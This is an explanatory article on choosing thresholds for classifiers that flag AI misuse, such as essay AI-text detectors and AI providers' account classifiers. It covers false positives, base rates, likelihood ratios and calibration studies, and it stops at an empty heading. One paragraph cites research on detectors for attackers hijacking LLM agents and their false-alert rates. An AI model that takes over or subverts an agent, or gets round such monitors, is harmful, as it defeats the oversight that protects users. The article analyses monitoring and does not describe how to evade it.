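# How to set thresholds for classifiers that flag AI misuse when false accusations are costly

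## What misuse classifiers do and what follows from a flag

A misuse classifier is a program that examines a text, a request or an account and estimates whether someone has used AI in a way that breaks a rule. Schools, universities and publishers run text detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a given text. Companies that sell access to AI models run provider classifiers on users' requests, the models' replies and whole accounts to look for misuse such as help with weapons, hacking or planned violence. Both kinds of classifier produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before a person faces consequences.

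In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in an essay for a course on world civilisation. A tutor from the university's support programme for autistic students had helped him with it. The professor gave the essay a zero and reported Newby for an academic integrity violation, citing a score of 100% from Turnitin, a text detector. Newby said that he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, but that AI had not written the essay. His parents ran it through two other detectors, and both put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. The university sent him to a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. He sued, and in January 2026 the judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to expunge it (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). Marber held that the university had acted without a valid basis, but did not decide who wrote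 the essay. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that the judge had found the allegations "completely false", but the decision contains no such finding.

In the other case, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, cut off a paying customer in April 2026. The customer, Belo, is an Argentine financial technology firm that had more than 60 Claude accounts. Anthropic wrote to the firm that automated systems had detected a high volume of signals of policy violations and that its team had reviewed them, according to the email quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. Anthropic did not name the rule involved. Staff lost access to the model, their integrations and their conversation histories, and the firm could appeal only through an online form. Belo regained access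 after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026).

Pato Molina, the Belo executive who made the case public, called it a false positive. Neither outlet reports that Anthropic confirmed this, and an outsider cannot tell whether a classifier misread harmless work or an employee broke a rule. Mistaken suspensions do not always begin with a classifier's score. When OpenAI restored a batch of accounts it had suspended incorrectly, it gave the cause on its status page only as "an issue".

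Newby's professor and Anthropic's safety team each had a signal that might be wrong. Both had to decide how strong the signal should be before they acted on it, and how drastic the action could be.

### From a case to a flag

Developers train a classifier on examples whose true status they know, such as essays by people and essays by language models (the systems behind chatbots). They adjust the program until its output separates the two groups as well as it can. The teaching centre at the University of Kentucky describes two common methods for detecting AI text. One compares a text's style and composition with known patterns in language models' writing, and the other learns the differences from large collections of human and AI writing. An AI provider can train a classifier in the same way on harmful and harmless requests.

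The classifier gives each new case a score for how closely it resembles misuse, and flags the case if the score is at or above a set threshold. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 70, an essay that scores 70 is flagged and one that scores 69 is not, even though their scores are nearly identical. A flag therefore signals possible misuse but does not establish guilt.

Products differ in what their scores measure, and the scores are easy to misread. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines its percentage as the amount of qualifying text that likely came from a language model. Newby's 100% therefore meant that the software attributed all of the qualifying text in his essay to AI, not that the attribution was certain. UW-Superior's *Canvas*, a guide for instructors at a Wisconsin university, explains the same figure as a likelihood, with a higher score meaning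 that AI is more likely to have generated or manipulated the submission. Under Turnitin's definition, a long essay with a single paragraph that is almost certainly AI-written would get a low percentage despite the strong evidence of AI use.

### Two errors and one threshold

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 cases, of which 900 are innocent and 100 are real misuse. Most innocent cases score low and most misuse scores high, but the two ranges overlap. According to the Kentucky centre, this happens with text because some people write in common, predictable phrases that look machine-made, and others edit AI text until it no longer looks that way. The invented figures below show what happens at three thresholds.

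| Threshold | Innocent cases flagged (of 900) | False-positive rate | Misuse cases flagged (of 100) | Detection rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9 | 1% | 60 | 60% | 40% |
| 70 | 27 | 3% | 85 | 85% | 15% |
| 50 | 90 | 10% | 95 | 95% | 5% |

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the classifier flags. At a threshold of 70, that is 27 out of 900, or 3%. The detection rate is the share of real misuse that it flags, here 85 out of 100. The miss rate is the share of real misuse that it fails to flag, here 15 out of 100, so the detection and miss rates always add up to 100%. The share of flagged people who are innocent is different from the false-positive rate, because it also depends on how common misuse is among the cases checked.

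Moving the threshold changes which cases are flagged but leaves their scores unchanged. Lowering it from 90 to 70 flags every case that scores in between, whether innocent or not. In the example, that catches 25 more cases of misuse and flags 18 more innocent people. Lowering it again to 50 catches only 10 more cases of misuse and flags 63 more innocent people. Raising the threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more misuse. As long as the scores of innocent cases and misuse overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors, and each extra detection tends to bring more false flags as the threshold drops into the range where most innocent cases lie.

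Statisticians plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. Each threshold gives one point, and the three in the table are (1%, 60%), (3%, 85%) and (10%, 95%). The curve runs from a threshold so high that nothing is flagged, where both rates are 0%, to one so low that everything is flagged, where both are 100%. Random guessing would give a straight diagonal line between those ends, and a useful classifier's curve lies above it.

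Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve. The operator in the example would need a better classifier, one with a higher curve, to catch 95% of misuse while flagging only 1% of innocent people, because changing the threshold only moves the operator along the same curve. A single accuracy figure hides this choice. The threshold of 70 gives the most correct results in the table, 958 out of 1,000, but that count treats a missed case and a wrongly flagged person as equally bad, and a school or company has to decide for itself whether they are.

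### Text detectors in schools and publishing

A text detector scores one document at a time. Schools are the main users, though editors also run detectors on submissions (Johnston, 2026, *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*).

The vendor sets the first cut-off, and the instructor decides what to do about scores above it. According to Turnitin's *Why is the AI Writing Detection report score showing as *%?*, the software shows an asterisk in place of any score from 1% to 19% and highlights no text, in order to avoid false positives. From 20% upwards, the instructor sees a number. Turnitin tells educators to weigh it against what they know of the student, the student's work and the institution's policy. Illinois Tech likewise tells its staff that Turnitin does not determine misconduct and that the percentage should not be the sole basis for action. A university can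 also decline to use detectors. The University of Kentucky has no institutional licence for one, and its teaching centre recommends against using them in assessment.

A vendor's display limit does not set the score at which an instructor should accuse a student. If the school doesn't either, two instructors in the same department may act on very different scores. Students can't easily notice this inconsistency. At Illinois Tech, only instructors can see the indicator, so a student learns of a score when an instructor brings it up.

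Even a correct flag does not establish a violation. The Kentucky centre points out that a detector cannot distinguish a paragraph generated entirely by AI from one that a student drafted and asked an AI tool to clean up. Some courses forbid both, and others allow the second. An "innocent case" in a school is therefore one in which the student followed the course's rules, which the detector has no access to.

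The mildest consequence of a flag is a conversation. Newby received a zero, a violation on his record and an order to attend the workshop within 30 days or be blocked from registering for courses. According to Plagiarism Today, the university treated these measures as non-disciplinary, although a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. Suspension can also come at once. Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* (2025) describes a lawsuit filed in February 2025 by a student in Yale's executive MBA programme, who alleged that the university had falsely accused him of using AI on a final exam and suspended him. In publishing there may be no formal penalty, but Johnston reports that writers fear for their reputations and future work, since an editor can act on a suspicion before the writer can rebut it.

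### Provider classifiers at AI companies

AI companies check far more than one document per person. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists methods including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files). A check may cover a single request, a conversation, an account or a whole organisation.

The company alone sets the thresholds, and there is usually more than one. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a first stage that sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and a second that looks for repetition. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high-risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. Anthropic also warns business customers who build on its models when violating behaviour across their entire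 account reaches certain thresholds. Neither company gives the threshold values in these documents. This is understandable, because published limits would tell abusers how much they could get away with, but it also means that customers cannot know how close their ordinary work is to a threshold.

Users see only the effects of a score, and sometimes they have not seen even those. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic promised to start telling users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns.

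The lightest sanction is a delay. OpenAI may hold back a reply while it runs a further automated check, and the user gets no reply if the request fails. If an account sends many biology or cybersecurity requests that OpenAI's systems rate as risky, OpenAI may temporarily run these checks on every request the account sends to certain models, whatever the subject. OpenAI says that a notice about these checks does not by itself mean it has found a violation. At this level, an innocent user who is wrongly flagged loses some time or one answer.

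A more severe response is to revoke the user's access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary revocation once suspicious activity passes defined thresholds, and acknowledges that the system may occasionally flag legitimate security research. If a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI can cut off only the user in question, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. OpenAI states in its general safety documentation that it blocks an identifier completely for a high-confidence violation and cannot currently unblock one.

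Bans and reports to the authorities are the most severe responses to a flag. Anthropic lists warnings, suspension and termination as its possible actions. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company may extend a ban to a person's other accounts and to attempts to open new ones. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, it may alert the parent to signs of acute distress. A false accusation can send police to an innocent person's home, while a missed case can leave a planned attack undiscovered. Missing a case of AI misuse in a school has no comparable consequence.

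### Inferred origin and readable conduct

The two settings differ most in what a person can check after the flag. A text detector infers where a text came from, and a professor can't confirm that inference by reading the essay. The University of Kentucky centre contrasts detectors with similarity checkers, the older plagiarism tools, which can identify the document that a passage matches. A detector provides only its own statistics, so any confirmation has to come from other evidence. In Newby's case, Plagiarism Today suggests, the university could have interviewed the tutors and examined the files he used to write the paper.

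A provider's classifier scores recorded conduct. If it flags a conversation about building a bomb, a reviewer can read what the user asked for, which bears directly on how much action the flag can justify. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without capturing intent. Even then, intent can remain unclear, because a novelist and a would-be attacker may type the same question, as may a security tester and a thief.

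Reviewers also need permission to read the record. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has employees confirm or correct the automated classification before it notifies a customer of abuse, but it skips this human review for customers it has approved for modified monitoring. Even when the company can read the record, this helps the accused only if the company says which part caused the problem. Belo's staff had written the conversations themselves but still did not know which policy they had allegedly broken.

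## What a flag proves: base rates and likelihood ratios

An instructor looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is that the student used AI. Working that out takes both the detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of all checked cases that really are misuse. The error rates alone are not enough because testers measure them by counting flags on essays whose authorship they already know, while the instructor has to infer authorship from a flag.

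### Counting right and wrong flags

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. Suppose it checks 10,000 essays for courses that forbid AI, and AI wrote 1% of them. The detector flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human essays, so only 16% of the 590 flagged essays are AI-written. If AI wrote half of the essays, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. The table adds a base rate between 1% and 50%.

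| Base rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 95% |

The last column, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are misuse. Every row uses the same detector and threshold. A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as 95% accurate, even though a flagged student in the first row is probably innocent.

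A higher threshold also raises the positive predictive value but causes more misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with a base rate of 10%, 51% of flags are correct at a threshold of 50, 76% at 70 and 87% at 90.

### The same calculation in odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts the calculation in a shorter form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

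Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not, so a base rate of 1% means prior odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a given result occurs in misuse than in innocent use. For a flag, it is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which for Schnell's detector is 95% ÷ 5%, or 19. Multiplying the prior odds by 19 gives posterior odds of 19 to 99, which is 19 chances in 118, or 16%, as in the table. If the base rate were 50%, the prior odds would be 1 to 1 and the posterior odds 19 to 1, or 95%.

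Correct flags, as a share of all cases, equal the base rate times the detection rate. Wrong flags equal one minus the base rate, times the false-positive rate. Dividing the first share by the second gives the odds that a flag is correct, which equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Writing it this way separates the quality of the evidence from the population being checked. The likelihood ratio depends on the classifier and its threshold, and the prior odds depend on whom the operator checks. A vendor can measure the likelihood ratio in a laboratory but cannot know the prior odds for a particular school.

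The odds form also shows that a case's score is more informative than whether it crossed the threshold. In the earlier example, a threshold of 70 flags 85% of misuse cases and 3% of innocent ones, a likelihood ratio of about 28. But scores of 90 or more occur in 60% of misuse cases and 1% of innocent ones, a ratio of 60, while scores from 70 to 89 occur in 25% and 2%, a ratio of 12.5. At a base rate of 10%, a case in the upper band has an 87% chance of being misuse, and a case in the lower band has a 58% chance. An instructor who knows only that the detector flagged both would put each at 76%.

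### Rare misuse among many accounts

Serious misuse of an AI company's models is likely to be far rarer than AI use in essays, so a flag from an equally accurate classifier is weaker evidence of misuse. Suppose a company checks one million accounts, of which 100 belong to people misusing its models. Its classifier detects 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. That produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to misusers.

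This classifier's likelihood ratio is 900, nearly 50 times that of Schnell's detector. But the prior odds of misuse are 1 to 9,999, so the odds that a flag is right are only about 1 to 11. For half of its flags to be right, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 90 in a million innocent accounts. For 95% to be right, the rate would have to fall to about five in a million. Catching every misuser would add only ten correct flags.

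In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) found the same problem in software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumes a small installation that produces one million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the software catches every intrusion record and falsely flags only 1 innocent record in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms are right. With a detection rate of 70%, the figure falls only slightly, to 58%. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it falls to about 2%, even if detection is perfect.

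In practice, the false-positive rate affects the likelihood ratio more than the detection rate does. Raising detection from 70% to 100% multiplies the ratio by only about 1.4, while the false-positive rates of real systems can differ by factors of hundreds. Several of the systems whose test results Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for this scenario. Axelsson also expected that a security officer would soon start ignoring alarms if half of them were false. He inferred this from studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

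Newer detectors have the same problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested programs that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software tools. When 2% of sessions contained an attack, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In 11 earlier evaluations that they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, so any positive predictive value from those tests would be far too high for a setting where attacks are rare. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, also reports the positive predictive value at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, so buyers can use the figure closest to their own situation.

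The best-known warning about screening for rare wrongdoing comes from a study of lie detectors. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies. It assumed a polygraph more accurate than the research supported and calculated the results at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Spies who fail (of 10) | Loyal employees who fail (of 9,990) | Share of failures who are spies |
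|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to spare loyal employees | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |

Neither option is attractive. The first puts about 200 loyal employees under suspicion for each spy it finds. The second lets eight of the ten spies pass, and most of the people who fail are innocent. The second option classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but trusting everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

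If the same hypothetical polygraph is used on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council concluded that the base rate affects the ratio of wrong to right results much more than either the test's accuracy or its threshold does. It therefore warned against assuming that a technique that works in a criminal investigation will work for screening a workforce. It advised that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should lead to further investigation and not to action against the employee. The Department of Energy later narrowed its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–07, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

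An AI company has an advantage over a polygraph examiner because it can often read the flagged conversations, whereas the council knew of no more accurate test to give the people who failed. A list on which 8% of the names are misusers may be a reasonable place for reviewers to start, since misusers are more than 800 times as common on it as among all users. But banning every account on the list would be a terrible decision, because 92% of them don't belong to misusers.

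### What "98% AI" measures

Schnell describes an instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and sees "98% AI-generated". None of the leading products measures the probability that the student cheated, although it is natural to read the score that way.

Turnitin's percentage is a share of the text, and so is the score that Pangram, another detector company, describes in *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026). Pangram scores a document in segments, and a result of 30% on a ten-page paper means that roughly three pages look AI-generated or AI-assisted. It reports its confidence separately. When Pangram advises that scores above 60% often warrant a conversation with the writer, the 60% therefore refers to how much of the text looks like AI output, not to how confident Pangram is.

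GPTZero, a third product, does report the model's probability that a document is human, AI or mixed. *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* gives the example of a human-written article polished by ChatGPT, which scored 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human. A score of 98% AI from GPTZero therefore means something different from the same score from Turnitin.

Even GPTZero's figure needs converting before it applies to a particular student. According to GPTZero's *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?*, a score of 90% means that the detector is right 90% of the time on similar documents. That rate depends partly on the share of those documents that AI wrote, which the explanation doesn't give. A score of 98% means odds of 49 to 1. If AI wrote half of the similar documents, the prior odds were even, so the likelihood ratio is also 49. In a course where AI wrote 5% of the essays, that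 ratio gives a 72% probability that AI wrote the flagged essay. If AI wrote 1% of them, the probability is 33%.

That is still the probability of AI writing, not of a violation, because GPTZero's AI class includes text that a person wrote and AI then rewrote, and some courses allow such rewriting.

No score can reach certainty either. Schnell shows that the probability could be exactly 100% only if no human could have written the essay. A human could still have written an essay that is unusually polished and much more typical of a chatbot than of a student.

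### Estimating an unknown base rate

Schools and companies do not know their base rates in advance, and some critics treat this as reason enough to reject detectors altogether. An operator can, however, estimate the base rate from the share of cases that the classifier flags. Every flag is either right or wrong, so:

flag rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

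base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use this formula, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to correct disease surveys for test errors. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains its derivation and limits.

A hypothetical college's detector flags 12% of essays and detects 85% of AI writing. The table shows the results per 1,000 essays if the actual false-positive rate is 1% and if it is 5%.

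| True false-positive rate | Estimated base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.1% | 111 | 9 | 93% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 74 | 46 | 62% |

The college sees 120 flags either way. It can't tell from its own records whether 9 or 46 of those students are innocent, so it needs to know the false-positive rate on essays like the ones it checks.

An operator that does not know the detection rate can still calculate an upper limit on the share of flags that are wrong. Wrong flags as a share of all cases cannot exceed the false-positive rate, so their share of all flags cannot exceed the false-positive rate divided by the flag rate. For this college, at most one flag in twelve is wrong if the false-positive rate is 1%, and at most five in twelve if it is 5%.

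*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides real figures for such a calculation. The researchers ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the three admissions cycles from 2020 to 2022, the detector flagged at least one essay from 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants. In 2025 it flagged 56.1%, even though the programme prohibited AI. The researchers assume that practically no applicant used AI in the earlier cycles, which would make essentially all of those flags wrong. If the false-positive rate has stayed at or below 1.4%, no more than one in 40 of the applicants flagged in 2025 is innocent. Under these assumptions, the same detector's flags went from almost all wrong to almost all right because many more applicants used AI.

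The calculation is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimate to 2.4%, which implies that more than half of the positive results were wrong. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, which was based on a study that tested only 32 uninfected people. A school that tried out a detector on one class's supervised essays would have the same problem.

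Sometimes the formula gives an impossible base rate, which shows that the error rates are wrong. If a vendor states a false-positive rate of 5% and the detector flags only 3% of a large batch of essays, the estimated base rate is negative, so the vendor's figure cannot be right for those essays. If the flag rate is above the stated detection rate, the estimated base rate is above 100%.

### Where the estimate breaks down

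An average base rate may not match the rate in any of the groups it covers. Suppose the college above has a false-positive rate of 1% and two courses of equal size. In one, 2% of students submit AI-written essays, and in the other, 24% do. The average is the 13% that the college estimated. But a flag is right 63% of the time in the first course and 96% in the second, so an instructor in the first course who relied on the college-wide figure of 93% would be far too confident in a flag. Estimating the base rate separately for each course helps only if the courses are large. In a class of 30, one more or one fewer flagged essay changes the flag rate by more than three percentage points.

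Differences of this size are plausible. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) reports that 19.4% of submissions at American universities scored above 80% AI, against 9.8% at British ones. In secondary schools in the US, the UK and Australia, the share was 5% to 6%, according to IT Brief UK. These flag rates include any mistakes the detector made. If 1% of innocent submissions scored that high everywhere, up to one flag in 20 would be wrong at American universities, and up to one in five at a secondary school with a 5% flag rate. Estimates can also go out of date. Turnitin (2026) reports that about 15% of essays have scored above 80% since October 2025, compared with 3% when it launched its detector in April 2023, although it changed the detector between those dates.

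The base rate also depends on what the school forbids. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that about half of the American university work that Turnitin checked showed at least some AI writing, compared with the 19.4% that scored above 80%. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) describes AI use among undergraduates as near universal. A course that bans all AI use and one that bans only AI drafting could have very different base rates with the same students. The detector's error rates would differ too, because an essay that AI has tidied up is misuse in the first course but allowed in the second.

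For AI companies, innocent customers may vary more than guilty ones. In the study of hijacked agents, changing only the mix of innocent sessions moved the positive predictive value between 3.9% and 11.7%, while the share of attacks stayed at 2%. The value was lowest when more of the innocent sessions were hard to tell from attacks.

A provider's flags on security researchers could be less reliable than its flags on other customers, even if misuse is more common among researchers. Suppose 10,000 of the million accounts belong to researchers, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones because testing defences looks much like attacking them. Suppose also that ten of the 100 misusers are in this group, making its base rate about ten times that of the other customers. If the classifier catches nine of these ten, it also wrongly flags about 500 researchers, so fewer than 2% of its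 flags in the group are right. If it wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, about 14% of the remaining flags are right. A company that knew only the base rates would mistakenly trust the flags on researchers more.

An instructor who runs a detector only on essays that already seem suspicious is checking a group with a higher base rate than the whole class, but the increase may be small. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had attributed to AI. Of the essays that the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero had classified 67.8% as AI. If GPTZero was right, the officers' suspicion had a likelihood ratio of about 2. At a base rate of 10%, suspicion that accurate would raise the probability of AI writing to only 19%. A flag from Schnell's detector would then raise it to 82%, compared with 68% for a student whom nobody had suspected.

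That last step is valid only if the detector errs no more often on suspicious-looking innocent essays than on other innocent essays. It may well err more often. If the instructor and the detector both react to smooth, predictable phrasing, multiplying the two likelihood ratios counts much of the same evidence twice. The polygraph has a similar weakness. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful people whom others believe to be guilty may show the same physical reactions as liars. An instructor who became suspicious because of an essay's style should therefore give a flag much less weight than its published error rates suggest. The flag adds more if the instructor became suspicious because the essay cites a book that does not exist, since the detector's result has little to do with whether the book is real.

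## How text detectors are calibrated and how their error rates shift

Every published false-positive rate comes from testing a detector on particular texts at a particular threshold. Whether that rate holds for a student's essay depends on how the tester set the threshold and how closely the essay resembles the test texts.

### Setting a threshold

Calibrating a detector means choosing a threshold that gives a known error rate. The tester first collects texts that people certainly wrote, ideally of the same kind as those the detector will judge. Many testers use texts from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The tester then runs the detector on these texts and, for a false-positive rate of 1%, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores, so that only ten of 1,000 human texts score at or above it. Next, the tester measures the detection rate at that threshold on texts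 known to come from AI. Finally, the tester checks whether the false-positive rate is still about 1% on human texts that weren't used to set the threshold.

Calibrating on a small set of human texts makes the false-positive rate unreliable. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, simulated the procedure many times with a target false-positive rate of 1%. At that target, their method needs at least 99 human texts to set a threshold. With 100 texts, the actual rate fell between 0.02% and 3.7% in 95% of the runs. With 1,000 texts, the range narrowed to 0.5% to 1.8%. A school that calibrated a detector on a hundred supervised essays could therefore wrongly flag almost four times as many students as it intended.

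Under a false-positive cap, an operator first fixes the maximum false-positive rate and then derives the threshold from it. Youden's rule, an alternative used in research, sets the threshold where the gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate is largest. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, this gap is 59 percentage points at a threshold of 90, 82 points at 70 and 85 points at 50. Youden's rule therefore gives a threshold of 50, which flags 90 innocent people, while a 1% cap gives a threshold of 90, which flags nine.

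Youden's rule gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false positives. In the example, however, an extra point of detection catches one more case of misuse, while an extra point of false positives flags nine more innocent people. The rule is a neutral way for researchers to compare detectors, but it makes little sense for a school that considers a wrongful accusation worse than a missed case. A cap on the false positive rate also implies a weighting of the two errors, but it limits the risk to innocent people directly.

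Operators need to calibrate a threshold for each detector, because the same score can mean different things on different detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) deliberately applied an uncalibrated threshold of 0.5 to 13 openly available detectors. On academic manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A detector that flags everything at 0.5 may still work at a higher threshold, so these rates reflect the choice of threshold more than the best performance each detector could achieve.

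### Commercial detectors under a cap

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero, with an older open-source one based on the language model RoBERTa. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each human passage, four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote one of similar length on the same topic.

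Jabarian and Imas then set each detector's threshold to meet a series of false-positive caps and measured how much AI text it missed. The ranges below cover the four models, from easiest to hardest to detect.

| False-positive cap | Pangram misses | Originality.ai misses | GPTZero misses | RoBERTa misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% | over 99% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% | over 99% |
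| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% | 97–98% |

Only Pangram caught nearly all the AI text while keeping its false positive rate within the 0.5% cap. GPTZero missed all the AI text under that cap but almost none under a 1% cap. It wrongly flagged about 14 human passages, or 0.7%, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. These passages scored as high as the AI texts, so the only threshold strict enough to avoid flagging them flagged nothing.

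At a threshold of 0.5, RoBERTa flagged 95% of the human passages, and at a threshold that avoided these false positives, it missed almost all the AI text. Calibration can correct a badly placed threshold, but RoBERTa gave human and AI texts much the same scores, so no threshold could separate them well.

Jabarian and Imas also applied Youden's rule to each genre separately. On novels and résumés, which averaged roughly 800 to 1,000 words, none of the commercial detectors wrongly flagged more than 0.5% of human passages. On the two kinds of review, which averaged about 80 and 133 words, the highest rates were 0.8% for Pangram, 2.2% for Originality.ai and 2.4% for GPTZero. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram reached 2.5% and GPTZero 3.3% in the worst genre, while Originality.ai returned no score for some passages. The best threshold for Pangram was 0.002 on restaurant reviews and 1.0 on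 novels, so no single threshold is best for every kind of text, even within one product.

These results somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors. The passages also included no student essays. They also tested a cap of 0.01%, or at most one wrong flag in 10,000 passages, but a sample of 1,992 is too small to confirm such a rate.

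Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial products at their default settings. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 4% overall and 10% of the fiction, although Jabarian and Imas had measured a rate of about 0.3% for it on novel excerpts. Flagging none of 495 passages is still compatible with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, and possibly more, because five passages by one author are not five independent tests.

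Turnitin also caps false positives. It told Times Higher Education that it tests its software to keep them under 1% and accepts missing some AI text in return (*‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, 2026). The article reports a small study of 81 essays in which Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human ones. However, its estimate of the percentage of AI text was often too high for essays with a little and consistently too low for essays with a lot. A school that sets its own cut-off on that percentage shouldn't assume that a score of 40% means AI wrote two-fifths of the essay.

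### Calibrating on an institution's own essays

An institution can measure false positives on the kind of writing it receives by running a detector on archived writing from before ChatGPT. Isley and colleagues did this with admissions essays from 2020 to 2022. They compared several definitions of a flag, because GPTZero and Pangram can label a document "AI" or "mixed", and GPTZero also reports a confidence level.

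| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged, 2020–2022 | Essays flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: AI, high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 29.4% |
| GPTZero: AI, any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 32.6% |
| GPTZero: AI or mixed, high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 44.9% |
| GPTZero: AI or mixed, any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 53.7% |
| Pangram: AI | 0–0.1% | 23.2% |
| Pangram: AI or mixed | 1.4–2.8% | 34.5% |

The middle column shows false-positive rates. The last column shows how much more each definition flags, but it is not a detection rate because nobody knows how many applicants used AI in 2025. Counting documents that GPTZero labels mixed, at any confidence, flags almost twice as many recent essays as the strictest definition does, and wrongly flags several times as many human-written ones.

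The researchers kept only the two definitions that wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of applicants on average: GPTZero's high-confidence AI label and Pangram's AI label. They applied the 1% cap to applicants rather than essays because each applicant submits several essays, any of which could be falsely flagged. Pangram's loosest definition flagged up to 2.8% of essays but 11.9% of applicants in a single pre-ChatGPT year.

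Essays written before late 2022 are a good calibration set only as long as people still write in much the same way. An institution can be sure that a newer text is human-written only if somebody supervised the writing, and a timed exam essay differs from coursework. Each year, the older coursework therefore becomes a less reliable guide to how current students write.

### Recent writing and AI editing

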